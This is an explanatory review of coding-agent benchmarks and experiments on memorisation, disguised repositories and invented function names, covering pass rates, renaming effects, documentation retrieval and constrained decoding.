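
ExpertCrowd-SWE, which the freelance network Toptal published in November 2026, has 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 programming languages. Engineers wrote a ticket, a reference solution and a grader for a project they knew well. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. The median ticket is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Agents work offline and cannot read later versions of the project. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of the tasks and kept the other 76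 private.

The benchmark gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria, and a run's score is normally

r = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If the patch fails a criterion that the task's author marked as essential, the total cannot exceed a cap, such as 0.60. A patch that earns 0.85 but fails an essential criterion would then score 0.60. Some tasks also have conditions that set the score to zero if the patch violates them, for example by editing the project's own tests.

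Most criteria test behaviour through the software's public interface, so an agent can usually choose its own names for internal functions. Every grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to an unchanged repository. For 35 tasks, the builders also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution. These checks make a fault like the one in the pylint task less likely.

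Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task, which left 3,495 scored runs.

| Model | Mean score (%) | Runs with full credit (%) | Tasks with full credit in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8 | 1 |
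| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 ± 3.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 ± 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two leading models usually completed much of the change, but about three-quarters of their runs left something missing or wrong. The difference between their mean scores is too small to rank them. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent and took fewer steps, with a median of 33 per run compared with 160 for Claude Opus 5.5.

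Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two leading models scored within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE (71.4% to 72.3%), but their scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE spanned 34.8 points. Partial credit cannot fully explain the wider spread, because the models' shares of runs with full credit also differ by up to 23.6 points. The benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses, and Vrdoljak and colleagues call the comparison indicative. Still, it shows that models with almost equal scores on one set of new tasks can score very differently on another.

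Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so a score of 67.3% is weak evidence of how an agent would do on ordinary tickets. The researchers also excluded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that reaches such a limit has often not finished, so the exclusions may have raised those two models' scores.

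The tasks are less familiar to the models than the code is, although the paper's title refers to "unfamiliar codebases". Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the repositories are public and probably in the training data, and they describe the benchmark as a test "in familiar-looking code, not in code no model has ever seen". Of the 100 tasks, 82 start from a version of the project dated August or September 2026, so some of the latest code may be new to the models, but most of each project is probably older.

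Low scores on these tasks are not evidence that unfamiliarity caused the failures. The changes are large, the tickets are short, and many tasks deliberately combine two kinds of work, such as improving speed and handling errors. ExpertCrowd-SWE does not compare similar tasks in projects that the models know well and projects that they do not, so it cannot measure the effect of unfamiliarity.

### Whether these benchmarks count invented names

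None of the benchmarks above reports how often agents use invented names, and a pass rate does not distinguish a call to a missing function from a mistake in logic. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro into categories such as wrong solution, syntax error, incorrect file and tool misuse. There was no separate category for invented names, so a call to a missing function would probably count as a wrong solution.

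*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) looks for hallucinations by agents and uses some SWE-bench tasks. On these tasks, it tests whether an agent resists a plausible but wrong explanation in an issue, not whether it invents names.

The file-naming test by Liang and colleagues comes closer, because the model has to produce a path without seeing the repository. But they score a nonexistent path the same as the path of a real file that needed no change. They could separate the two by checking each wrong answer against the project's list of files.

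SWE-Bench Pro provides indirect evidence about names that an agent is supposed to create. When Deng and colleagues removed the list of requirements and the names that the tests expected, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Because they removed the requirements and the names together, the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the missing names. Arjmandi's study cannot isolate the effect of names either. About 30 of its 179 private tasks had tests that import exact internal names, but Arjmandi did not record which ones.

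Counting the invented names in finished patches would also miss many of them, because an agent that calls a missing function often gets an error when it runs the code and can then correct the call before submitting. A full count would need a record of every step. The platform that ran ExpertCrowd-SWE saved such records for all its runs, but Vrdoljak and colleagues do not report how many errors came from names that did not exist.

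## Repositories rewritten so that their names are no longer familiar

Researchers can isolate the effect of familiarity by giving an agent the same task twice, once in the original repository and once in a disguised copy. Comparisons of public and private code cannot do this, because the tasks change along with the codebase. The copy has the same behaviour, bug and tests as the original, but its names, layout or wording have changed. In these experiments, an unfamiliar codebase is a known project in a form that no model has seen. If the pass rate is lower on the copy, the agent may have relied on recognising the original. This inference holds only if the copy is not harder for some other reason.

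### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

Chen and colleagues first tested whether models remembered tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model from the most general to the most specific, without giving it the repository. After each round, they checked the model's answers for correct details that the prompt had not yet contained. Every model gave such details in more than 65% of tasks. This figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function. Recalling parts of the patch or tests is stronger evidence of memory, and every model did that for more than 18% of tasks.

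Chen and colleagues then built SchrodingerRepo, a system that changes four things about each task:

1. A language model rewords the issue and drops names that the task does not need. A second model checks that every requirement is still there, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. A translator replaces the project-owned names throughout the repository.
3. A program shuffles the functions and classes within a file, while keeping any definition that another one needs at load time ahead of it.
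4. A model rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but does the same thing, bug included.

To rename a repository, a program collects the names that the project defines, but not those of Python or outside libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word with a plausible substitute. In Django, `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, so the class `QuerySet`, which represents a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`. `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too, and the new names keep the original conventions for capitals and underscores. File and folder names change in the same way.

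The files on disk keep their original names. When the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet` and changes the names in the results before the agent sees them. It also translates the agent's edits back so the project's tests can run on the patch.

Chen and colleagues ran the test suite on shuffled and rewritten code, and kept a version only if previously passing tests still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with their originals for each of the four changes. The test runs do not check the renaming, which does not change the code itself and depends on the translator working correctly.

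### Lower pass rates and longer searches

All four models ran in mini-swe-agent, and the scores for disguised repositories are averages over three versions of each task. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks with the most evidence of leakage. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026.

| Model | Pass rate, original (%) | Renaming only (%) | All four changes (%) | Actions per task, original and all four changes |
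|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 20.5 and 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 11.3 and 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 46.2 and 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | 42.3 | 51.0 and 92.4 |

Renaming alone lowered the three tested models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by 2.0 points but did not lower the two GPT models' scores. Shuffling lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points and rewriting by 1.2 to 2.8, but Chen and colleagues made these two changes only in the files or passages that the reference patch touches, whereas they applied the renaming to the whole repository. The results therefore do not show that names matter more than layout.

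Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost the most, 14.4 points, on tasks selected for evidence of leakage. Memorisation would explain this drop, but so would unusual sensitivity to any change, and the model did not attempt the other 200 tasks.

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash used most of their additional actions (81.6% and 83.6%, respectively) to move around the repository, search, read and run small experiments. DeepSeek-v4-Flash more than doubled its actions and lost the fewest points. It might have lost more if the limit had been lower than 250 actions per task.

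One Django task illustrates the extra searching. Django generates methods with names like `get_status_display`, and the bug is that a generated method overwrites one the developer wrote. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display`, found the right file immediately and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the naming pattern was `render_%s_label` and the file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries`. The agent listed folders, searched source and test files, built a small reproduction of the bug, and submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

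Chen and colleagues also tested models on rewritten versions of three other projects (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink), using 144 questions. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and renaming alone accounted for 3.95 points of the drop. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but it took 43% more actions.

### How large a drop the control could miss

If the disguise only removes familiarity, it should not lower a model's pass rate on tasks the model cannot have memorised. Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's pass rate was 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder.

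The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points either way. Because both runs used the same tasks, the true margin is probably narrower. It would be about 5.6 points if five tasks changed from pass to fail and five changed from fail to pass.

On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the repositories lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11.2 points from 46.8, a relative drop of 24%. The same relative drop on the newer tasks would be between four and five tasks, or about 4 points. The control could easily fail to detect a drop of that size. Even if the model had lost five tasks and gained none, a standard two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. Averaging over several disguised versions would reduce the noise between runs but not increase the number of tasks.

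The number of actions is more informative because every task contributes to it, solved or not. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. One would expect this if the model was already familiar with the Verified repositories but had to explore the others even without the disguise. It also used more actions on the newer tasks when neither set was disguised (15.8 against 11.3). However, the two sets also differ in difficulty and source projects, and the comparison covers only one model.

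### Names that mislead

`LedgerSuite` is an unfamiliar name for a database query, but it is also misleading. A ledger is a book of accounts, so a developer new to the project might look for database code elsewhere. An agent could lose time over such a name without having memorised anything.

Experiments that compare meaningless names with misleading ones can separate the effect of losing a familiar name from the effect of being misled by its replacement. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked small open models to predict the output of 20 short functions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. For these two models, meaningless names lowered accuracy by at most one point, while misleading names lowered it by 11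 to 12 points.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found a similar pattern in models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. When they replaced names in a function with names from an unrelated one, the models' descriptions often moved towards what the unrelated function does. Names had less effect in a control task where the model could infer the answer from nearby code.

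Stronger models may be less affected by misleading names, and the substitutes in SchrodingerRepo are less misleading than names chosen to deceive. But Chen and colleagues tested only one style of replacement, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much of the 6.0 to 7.4 points comes from misleading words. Repeating the runs with close synonyms, and again with neutral placeholders, would help to separate the effect of misleading words from that of unfamiliar names.

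### Tests that require the old names

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) examined more directly whether a drop in performance after renaming shows that a model relied on memory. In its 111 tasks, a model must write a specification in TLA+, a language for describing how concurrent systems behave. A program called a model checker can confirm that the renamed version of a task allows exactly the same behaviour as the original. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 28.3% to 18.2% and GPT-5's from 9.2% to 7.0%.

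Most of the drop came from the grading. In 78 of the tasks, the checker looked for at least one name that the task description did not mention. A model can guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not `Octvcq`, which replaced it in one task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11.3% of its attempts at these 78 tasks before renaming and none afterwards. When Bisharat and colleagues graded 90 of the 111 tasks by behaviour and ignored names, Claude Opus 4.8's drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 7.3. GPT-5's drop shrank from 2.4 points to zero.

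SchrodingerRepo may have a milder form of this problem. In the pylint task whose hidden tests require the unstated name `get_annotation`, an agent working in the original repository might choose that name because it fits the project's vocabulary. A disguised repository has a different vocabulary, and the translator restores only substitutions that have already appeared in the session, so a sensible new name could fail the test. A drop of 6.0 to 7.4 points amounts to 30 to 37 tasks. OpenAI found unstated requirements in about 49 of the Verified tasks it audited, but models fail many of those even without renaming, so the grading probably explains only part of the drop.

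### Separating memory from the cost of new names

Bisharat and colleagues also created a case in which they knew what the models had seen. They split their tasks into two halves and trained one copy of an open model on each half, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They then compared the cost of renaming on familiar and new tasks:

D = (c − r)_seen − (c − r)_unseen

Here c is the pass rate with the original names and r the pass rate with new ones, both averaged over tasks. The second bracket is the drop in pass rate from new names when the model has no memory of the task. D is the additional drop on tasks the model has seen, which could be due to memory.

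| Model | Cost on unseen tasks (points) | Extra cost on seen tasks, D (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

The brackets give 95% intervals, and answers were graded by behaviour. Renaming lowered Qwen's pass rate by about 8.2 points on tasks it had trained on, and 4.9 of those points would have been lost without any memory of the tasks. Memory clearly affected the probabilities that the models gave to the reference answers. Training on a task raised them, and renaming removed about half of the gain. But 90 tasks were too few to measure memory's effect on pass rates with any precision. The models wrote short specifications from a description, so renaming may affect an agent that can read a repository differently.

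Extra searching does not prove that a model has lost the use of its memory either, because the changes may make a repository harder to navigate. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rearranged SWE-bench Verified repositories without changing their behaviour. It routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, placed decoys beside the file that needed fixing and moved constants into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Chen and colleagues also found lower scores and more exploration, but the changes in *RepoMirage* would slow down even a developer who had never seen the project.

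### When renaming has little effect

New names now seem to make almost no difference to strong models on short programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, inserted 610 single-line faults into solutions to LeetCode problems and asked three models to find the faulty line by reading the code. Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults. Replacing variable names with single letters changed their accuracy by at most one percentage point, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. Restructuring loops and conditions lowered Luna 6's accuracy by up to 3.8 points.

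These results are compatible with those from SchrodingerRepo. The programs were mostly under 25 lines long and came with a description of what they should do, so the models had nothing to search for. Scores were also too close to 100% for the experiment to have detected a small benefit from names. An agent in a repository with thousands of files uses names to decide which files to open, and this part of the work expanded most when Chen and colleagues changed the names.

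De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, compared older and newer bugs in Java projects. They replaced names with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops. On 409 bugs from Defects4J, a long-established collection, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 77.3% to 72.4%. On 37 bugs from 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data, the rate barely changed, from 68.1% to 68.4%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but GPT-4o-mini, which had only 15 of the newer bugs, lost 8.7 points on them.

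De Koning and colleagues included only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in the original form. Some of those fixes were lucky, which inflates the original score, so part of the drop would appear even if the changes had no effect. This selection cannot explain why Claude's score fell only on the older bugs, but the 37 newer bugs are too few to rule out a similar fall. Four open models, whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, tended to lose more on code that was more predictable to them, which also suggests that the models relied on memory.

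In this experiment, renaming usually hurt performance only when combined with structural changes. The models received the faulty function in the prompt, so again they did not have to find it. Synonyms are also less likely to mislead a model than words like `Ledger`.

### What models write in place of the new names

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, recorded which names models used in a task involving Pydantic, a Python data-checking library very familiar to them. The task was to move two small web applications from version 1 of the library to version 2. The models saw a description of the task but no files, so they had to work from memory.

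In 32 of 36 trials, the result passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed the library's interface, changing `BaseModel` to `RexBase`, for example. After that, the result passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials across seven families of models. The models had benefited from ordinary knowledge of a public library, which a developer would want them to have. That knowledge is useless for a private library that does a similar job under other names.

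In 52 further trials, Mohammadi and colleagues supplied new names for 5, 10 or 19 of the library's identifiers and checked which names the models wrote.

| Identifiers renamed | Only the new name (%) | Old and new names mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 8 |
| 10 | 18 | 35 |
| 19 | 18 | 39 |

When five identifiers were renamed, the models used only the old name in 62% of cases. When ten or more were renamed, they also began to write names that belonged to neither the original nor the renamed version. An old name can fail just as an invented one does, because the renamed library no longer includes it. The heavily renamed programs often failed to load.

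Models did far better with four fictional libraries, for which they had no old names to reuse, when the prompt included the rules and source files. They met at least 9 of the 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials. Without the rules and source files, they completed none of the 154 migrations. The two experiments differ in more than familiarity, since the second supplied complete source files. Still, they suggest that models may produce more wrong names in a codebase that closely resembles a famous one under different names than in one that resembles nothing they know.

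## Experiments on invented functions, methods and parameters

A program can import only real packages and still call a method that one of them lacks, pass a parameter that a function does not accept, or rely on a helper that the project does not define. Some researchers study these errors by varying how familiar a library is to the model. Others test whether missing information causes the errors by giving the model the missing names and measuring how many errors disappear.

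Few of these experiments count invented names directly. Most measure valid calls, compilation or pass rates, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### What can be missing

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reviewed 60 papers and sorted code hallucinations by what the code conflicts with: facts about languages and libraries, the user's request, or the environment in which the code runs. Invented names appear under both facts and environment, so sorting them by what is missing is simpler here. The NumPy, OpenAI and PyTorch examples in the table are based on examples in the review.

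| What is missing | Example | When Python reports it |
|---|---|---|
| A function or method | `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | When the line runs |
| A name in an import | `from openai import ChatAPI` | When the file loads |
| A parameter | `sorted(users, order="desc")` | When the line runs |
| A project-owned helper | `fetch_account_record(42)` | When the line runs |
| A feature of another version | `torch.compile(model)` before PyTorch 2.0 | When the line runs |

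Python looks up most names only when it reaches them, so a call to a missing function inside an error handler can go unnoticed until the handler first runs. In Java or TypeScript, a compiler checks names throughout the program before it runs, so an invented method normally stops the build. Some functions accept any parameter name and ignore those they do not use, so an invented parameter produces no error.

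The review by Gao and colleagues lists `requests.get("url", data={"k": "v"})` as a hallucinated or misused call. It is a misuse rather than an invention, because every name in it is real, and Python runs it without reporting the mistake. The call sends its data in the body of the request, whereas most servers expect a GET request to carry data in the address, which is what the `params` parameter is for.

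*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* gives a rough estimate of how often six models invent library features, using three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. The study counted 8.1% to 40% of responses as using features that do not exist, depending on the model and the tasks. It counted a response if the code failed with a missing attribute, a failed import, a missing module or a type error. Type errors can also arise when code combines real functions wrongly, which inflates the count. The count also misses invented names on lines that never ran. The models were old or small: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

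### Rarely used functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how errors depend on how rare a function is. The benchmark has 622 short Python tasks, each needing a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries. A comment describes what the call should do, and the prompt stops at `response = client.` for the model to continue.

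They estimated how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code. Rare functions occur at most 10 times, medium ones 11 to 100 times, and common ones more than 100 times. A call was valid if it fitted a dummy copy of the target function that had the same required and optional arguments. No call reached a real cloud service, so a valid call could still contain a wrong value. The table gives the percentage of valid calls.

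| Model | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8 | 52.7 | 12.4 |

These models are now outdated, but the study is unusual in reporting how they failed. Of the 267 tasks with rare functions, GPT-4o made a valid call in 103. It called a function that does not exist in 87 (33%), the right function with the wrong arguments in 55, and a different real function in 22. It failed for any reason in only 6% of the tasks with common functions, so it invented functions at least five times as often when the function was rare.

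An invented name can come from the wording of a comment, as in one of CodeGemma-7B's errors. Given the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", the model called `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The invented name follows the library's conventions and describes the task well.

Rarity may not explain the whole difference. Jain and colleagues tried to include functions with few and many required arguments in every group, but rare functions may also have longer or less predictable names. The pattern is still consistent with the theoretical link between rare facts and hallucination.

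### Private libraries

A company's internal library is an extreme case of rarity because no public code uses it. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated such a library by renaming pandas, a popular Python library for tables of data. Pandas became `monkey`, its `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame`, and its method `isin` became `iscontain`. On 101 problems, the pass rate of Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, fell from 18.88% to 1.47%.

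They then added to the prompt the name, parameters and a one-sentence description of every function used in the reference solution. They did the same for a renamed version of NumPy, a library for numerical work, and for TorchData, a real library too new to be in their main model's training data. The table gives Codex's pass rates as percentages.

| Library | Problems | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
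|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed pandas | 101 | 1.47 | 3.58 |
| Renamed NumPy | 101 | 6.95 | 8.59 |
| TorchData | 50 | 7.16 | 25.03 |

The descriptions helped far more with the new library than with the renamed ones. Interference from the old names could explain this, as it could in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, whose models kept writing Pydantic's original names after the renaming. But Zan and colleagues did not record which names Codex wrote. The TorchData problems were also easier in one respect, since 60% needed only one function. With the renamed NumPy, the main obstacle was writing numerical expressions such as `a[:, None]+b*2`, and a list of functions helps little with those.

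Researchers have since repeated this test with newer models and libraries, and the results appear below with other evidence on complete documentation.

### Changed versions

A name can also be right for one version of a library and wrong for another. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries, most of them in versions released between 2021 and 2023. Each prompt states the required version, and hidden tests run the solution with that version installed. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems.

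One problem requires a violin plot, a chart of how data are distributed, in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The name had been correct in earlier versions, so the model used an outdated parameter rather than inventing one.

Misra and colleagues chose versions that most of the models could have seen in training, so failures on their benchmark do not show that a model lacked the information. The benchmark tests whether a model can distinguish between versions. Problems about newly added features were the hardest, with success rates of about 25% to 50%. When a function kept its name but changed its behaviour, models succeeded about 55% to 65% of the time. This suggests that new names add difficulty, although the two groups contain different problems.

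### Supplying documentation

The most common remedy is documentation retrieval, in which a program searches the library's documentation for entries related to the task and adds them to the prompt. To find out which information matters, Jain and colleagues always gave StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, the entry for the correct function.

| Information in the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls (%) |
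|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.8 |
| Function name | 36 | 52.7 |
| Function name and short description | 79 | 53.2 |
| Function name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.8 |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8 |

Giving the model the correct name alone removed only about a fifth of the invalid calls, because the model still had to guess the arguments. With the argument list, the share of invalid calls fell from 58.2% to 13.2%, so missing information accounted for about three-quarters of the invalid calls. The experiment does not show how many of the remaining errors were invented names.

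Real search programs often return the wrong entry. When the retrieved entry was right only half the time, the share of StarCoder2-3B's calls that were valid rose from 11.6% to 46.1% for rare functions but fell from 84.4% to 67.3% for common ones. For common functions, the model did as well as it had without retrieval only when the retrieved entry was right more than 80% of the time.

GPT-4o lost even more. The table shows its percentage of valid calls, again with a search that finds the right entry half the time.

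| Use of documentation | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |
| Always | 54.6 | 53.3 | 47.9 |
| Only when a check fails | 94.2 | 82.0 | 55.4 |

With retrieval always on, GPT-4o scored close to 50% in every group. It seems to have followed whatever entry it received, even when it would have called the right function without one. In those cases it probably called a real but incorrect function instead, though Jain and colleagues do not classify these errors.

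Their solution was to let the model write the call first. The system then retrieved documentation only if the function was missing from an index of real names, or if the model had given any part of the name a probability below 0.8, which can help flag a guess. GPT-4o's first attempt triggered retrieval in 3% of the common tasks and 51% of the rare ones.

The index check is less effective alone. With StarCoder2-3B, 36.0% of calls to rare functions were valid when the system used only this check, compared with 46.1% when it always retrieved documentation. The check can catch calls to functions that do not exist, but not calls to a real function that is wrong for the task or is given the wrong arguments.

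Even correct documentation can lower a model's pass rate. When Zan and colleagues gave CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter model, descriptions of exactly the functions it needed from the ordinary, familiar pandas library, its pass rate fell from 14.24% to 11.21%. Their own version of the model, trained on code with such descriptions, improved from 13.58% to 19.96%, so the original model's drop may have come from unfamiliarity with the format.

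### Restricting the model to names that exist

A model can ignore documentation in its prompt, but in restricted decoding, a second program removes invalid options as the model writes. The completion tool by Svyatkovskiy and colleagues similarly ranked a list of valid names, but restricted decoding works with models that write whole passages of code.

In *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) applied monitor-guided decoding to the name that follows a dot in Java. In a hypothetical example, the object `accounts` belongs to a class with three methods, `findById`, `findByEmail` and `save`, and the class is in a file the model has not seen.

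1. The model writes `return accounts.` and the dot triggers the second program, which the paper calls a monitor.
2. The monitor asks a static analyser what may follow. The analyser reads the whole repository, works out the class of `accounts` and returns the three method names.
3. The model gives the next token `get` a probability of 60%, `find` 15% and `save` 5%. The other 20% goes to tokens that cannot begin any of the three names.
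4. The monitor blocks every token that cannot begin a valid name. The probabilities of the others grow in proportion until they add up to 100%, so `find` now has 75% and `save` 25%.
5. If the model picks `find`, the monitor discards `save` and keeps the possible endings `ById` and `ByEmail`.
6. Once the model has finished a valid name and written a character such as `(`, the monitor withdraws until the next dot.

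For each token t, step 4 calculates

p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(u) · p(u)

where p(t) is the model's original probability, m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one, and the sum runs over all tokens u. The model can no longer write `accounts.getUser`. If it samples from the new probabilities, however, it has a 25% chance of writing `save`, which exists but does not look anything up.

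Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 1,420 Java methods from 100 repositories that became public after the models' training data ended. The model had to complete a method from a dot onwards, with 10,538 starting points in all. They measured how often the repository compiled with the new code, and how often the first name after the dot matched the developer's. The percentages below are for six attempts per starting point, and the arrows show the effect of the restriction.

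| Model | Code compiles | First name matches |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 60.0 → 73.0 | 82.4 → 88.4 |
| SantaCoder with class definitions in the prompt | 64.6 → 75.0 | 84.9 → 89.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 62.7 → 74.3 | 86.2 → 91.2 |

The restriction removed about a third of the compilation failures for text-davinci-003 and for SantaCoder without the definitions. Because it only prevents invalid names after a dot, such names must have contributed to at least that share of the failures. Other errors kept the remaining code from compiling.

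In the second row, adding class definitions from other files to the prompt raised SantaCoder's compilation rate by 4.6 points, and the restriction then added another 10.4. The model must still have been writing invalid names after receiving the definitions, though some definitions may have been cut off because they could fill only a fifth of the prompt. SantaCoder is also very small by current standards, with 1.1 billion parameters, and text-davinci-003 dates from 2022.

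A model restricted to names that exist can still choose the wrong one. Under this restriction, the first name text-davinci-003 generated differed from the developer's in 8.8% of cases. These names can't have been invented, and some may have been valid alternatives.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended the restriction from names after a dot to the types of whole expressions in TypeScript. Before accepting a token, their system checks whether any continuation could turn the unfinished program into a well-typed one. An ordinary type checker cannot do this because it works only on finished programs. If none could, the system sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

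In one example, the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`. The variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which would not compile. The system rejected this continuation and searched for operations that lead from a number to a string. It found that `num` has a `toString` method that returns a string, so it allowed `.toString()`, and the model completed the program correctly.

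On TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming problems, the method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote or translated code. The number of correct solutions rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, so a model that had solved 50 problems would now solve 52 or 53. When models repaired code that did not compile, correct repairs rose by 37%. These problems do not involve unfamiliar libraries, and the errors include wrong types as well as undeclared names. Mündler and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that code can compile and still be wrong, but little evidence about invented project-owned names.

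### Agents that search and run code

A coding agent can look up a name before using it, or run the code and read the error message. Misra and colleagues tested both options on their version problems, using a document search and, separately, giving one error report from a visible test to models that had failed. The figures are percentages of problems solved on the hidden tests, with standard errors of about 3 points.

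| Model | Alone | With document search | After an error report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so complete documentation would probably produce larger gains than these. The gains from error reports may come partly from the wording of the tests. For example, when GPT-4o-mini's violin plot failed, the error message included the names of both correct parameters, which a developer's own tests would rarely provide.

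Misra and colleagues also ran three models as agents, each with three different web search tools. They tested each combination with and without a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could run code against the required version. The sandbox improved scores for eight of the nine combinations, by 4 to 25 points. With DuckDuckGo, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41.7% to 55.3%.

Search without a sandbox did not reliably help. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems in a single answer, but only 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent that could search but not run code. Misleading search results may have contributed, as in the experiment with cloud functions, but so may the agent program's own prompts and steps. Even with the sandbox, GPT-4o's best score was 50.0%.

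The study reports pass rates but not invented names, and its agents are more than a year old. Running the code reveals an invented name only if the agent's tests execute the line that contains it.

### Errors that remain with the right documentation

In 2026 two studies gave newer models the documentation for every function that the reference solution needed, so failed searches for documentation could not explain the errors. Both used the same two Python libraries, first released in 2024, as stand-ins for private ones. These were ndonnx, which handles arrays of numbers (169 tasks), and numba-cuda, which runs Python on Nvidia's graphics chips (187 tasks).

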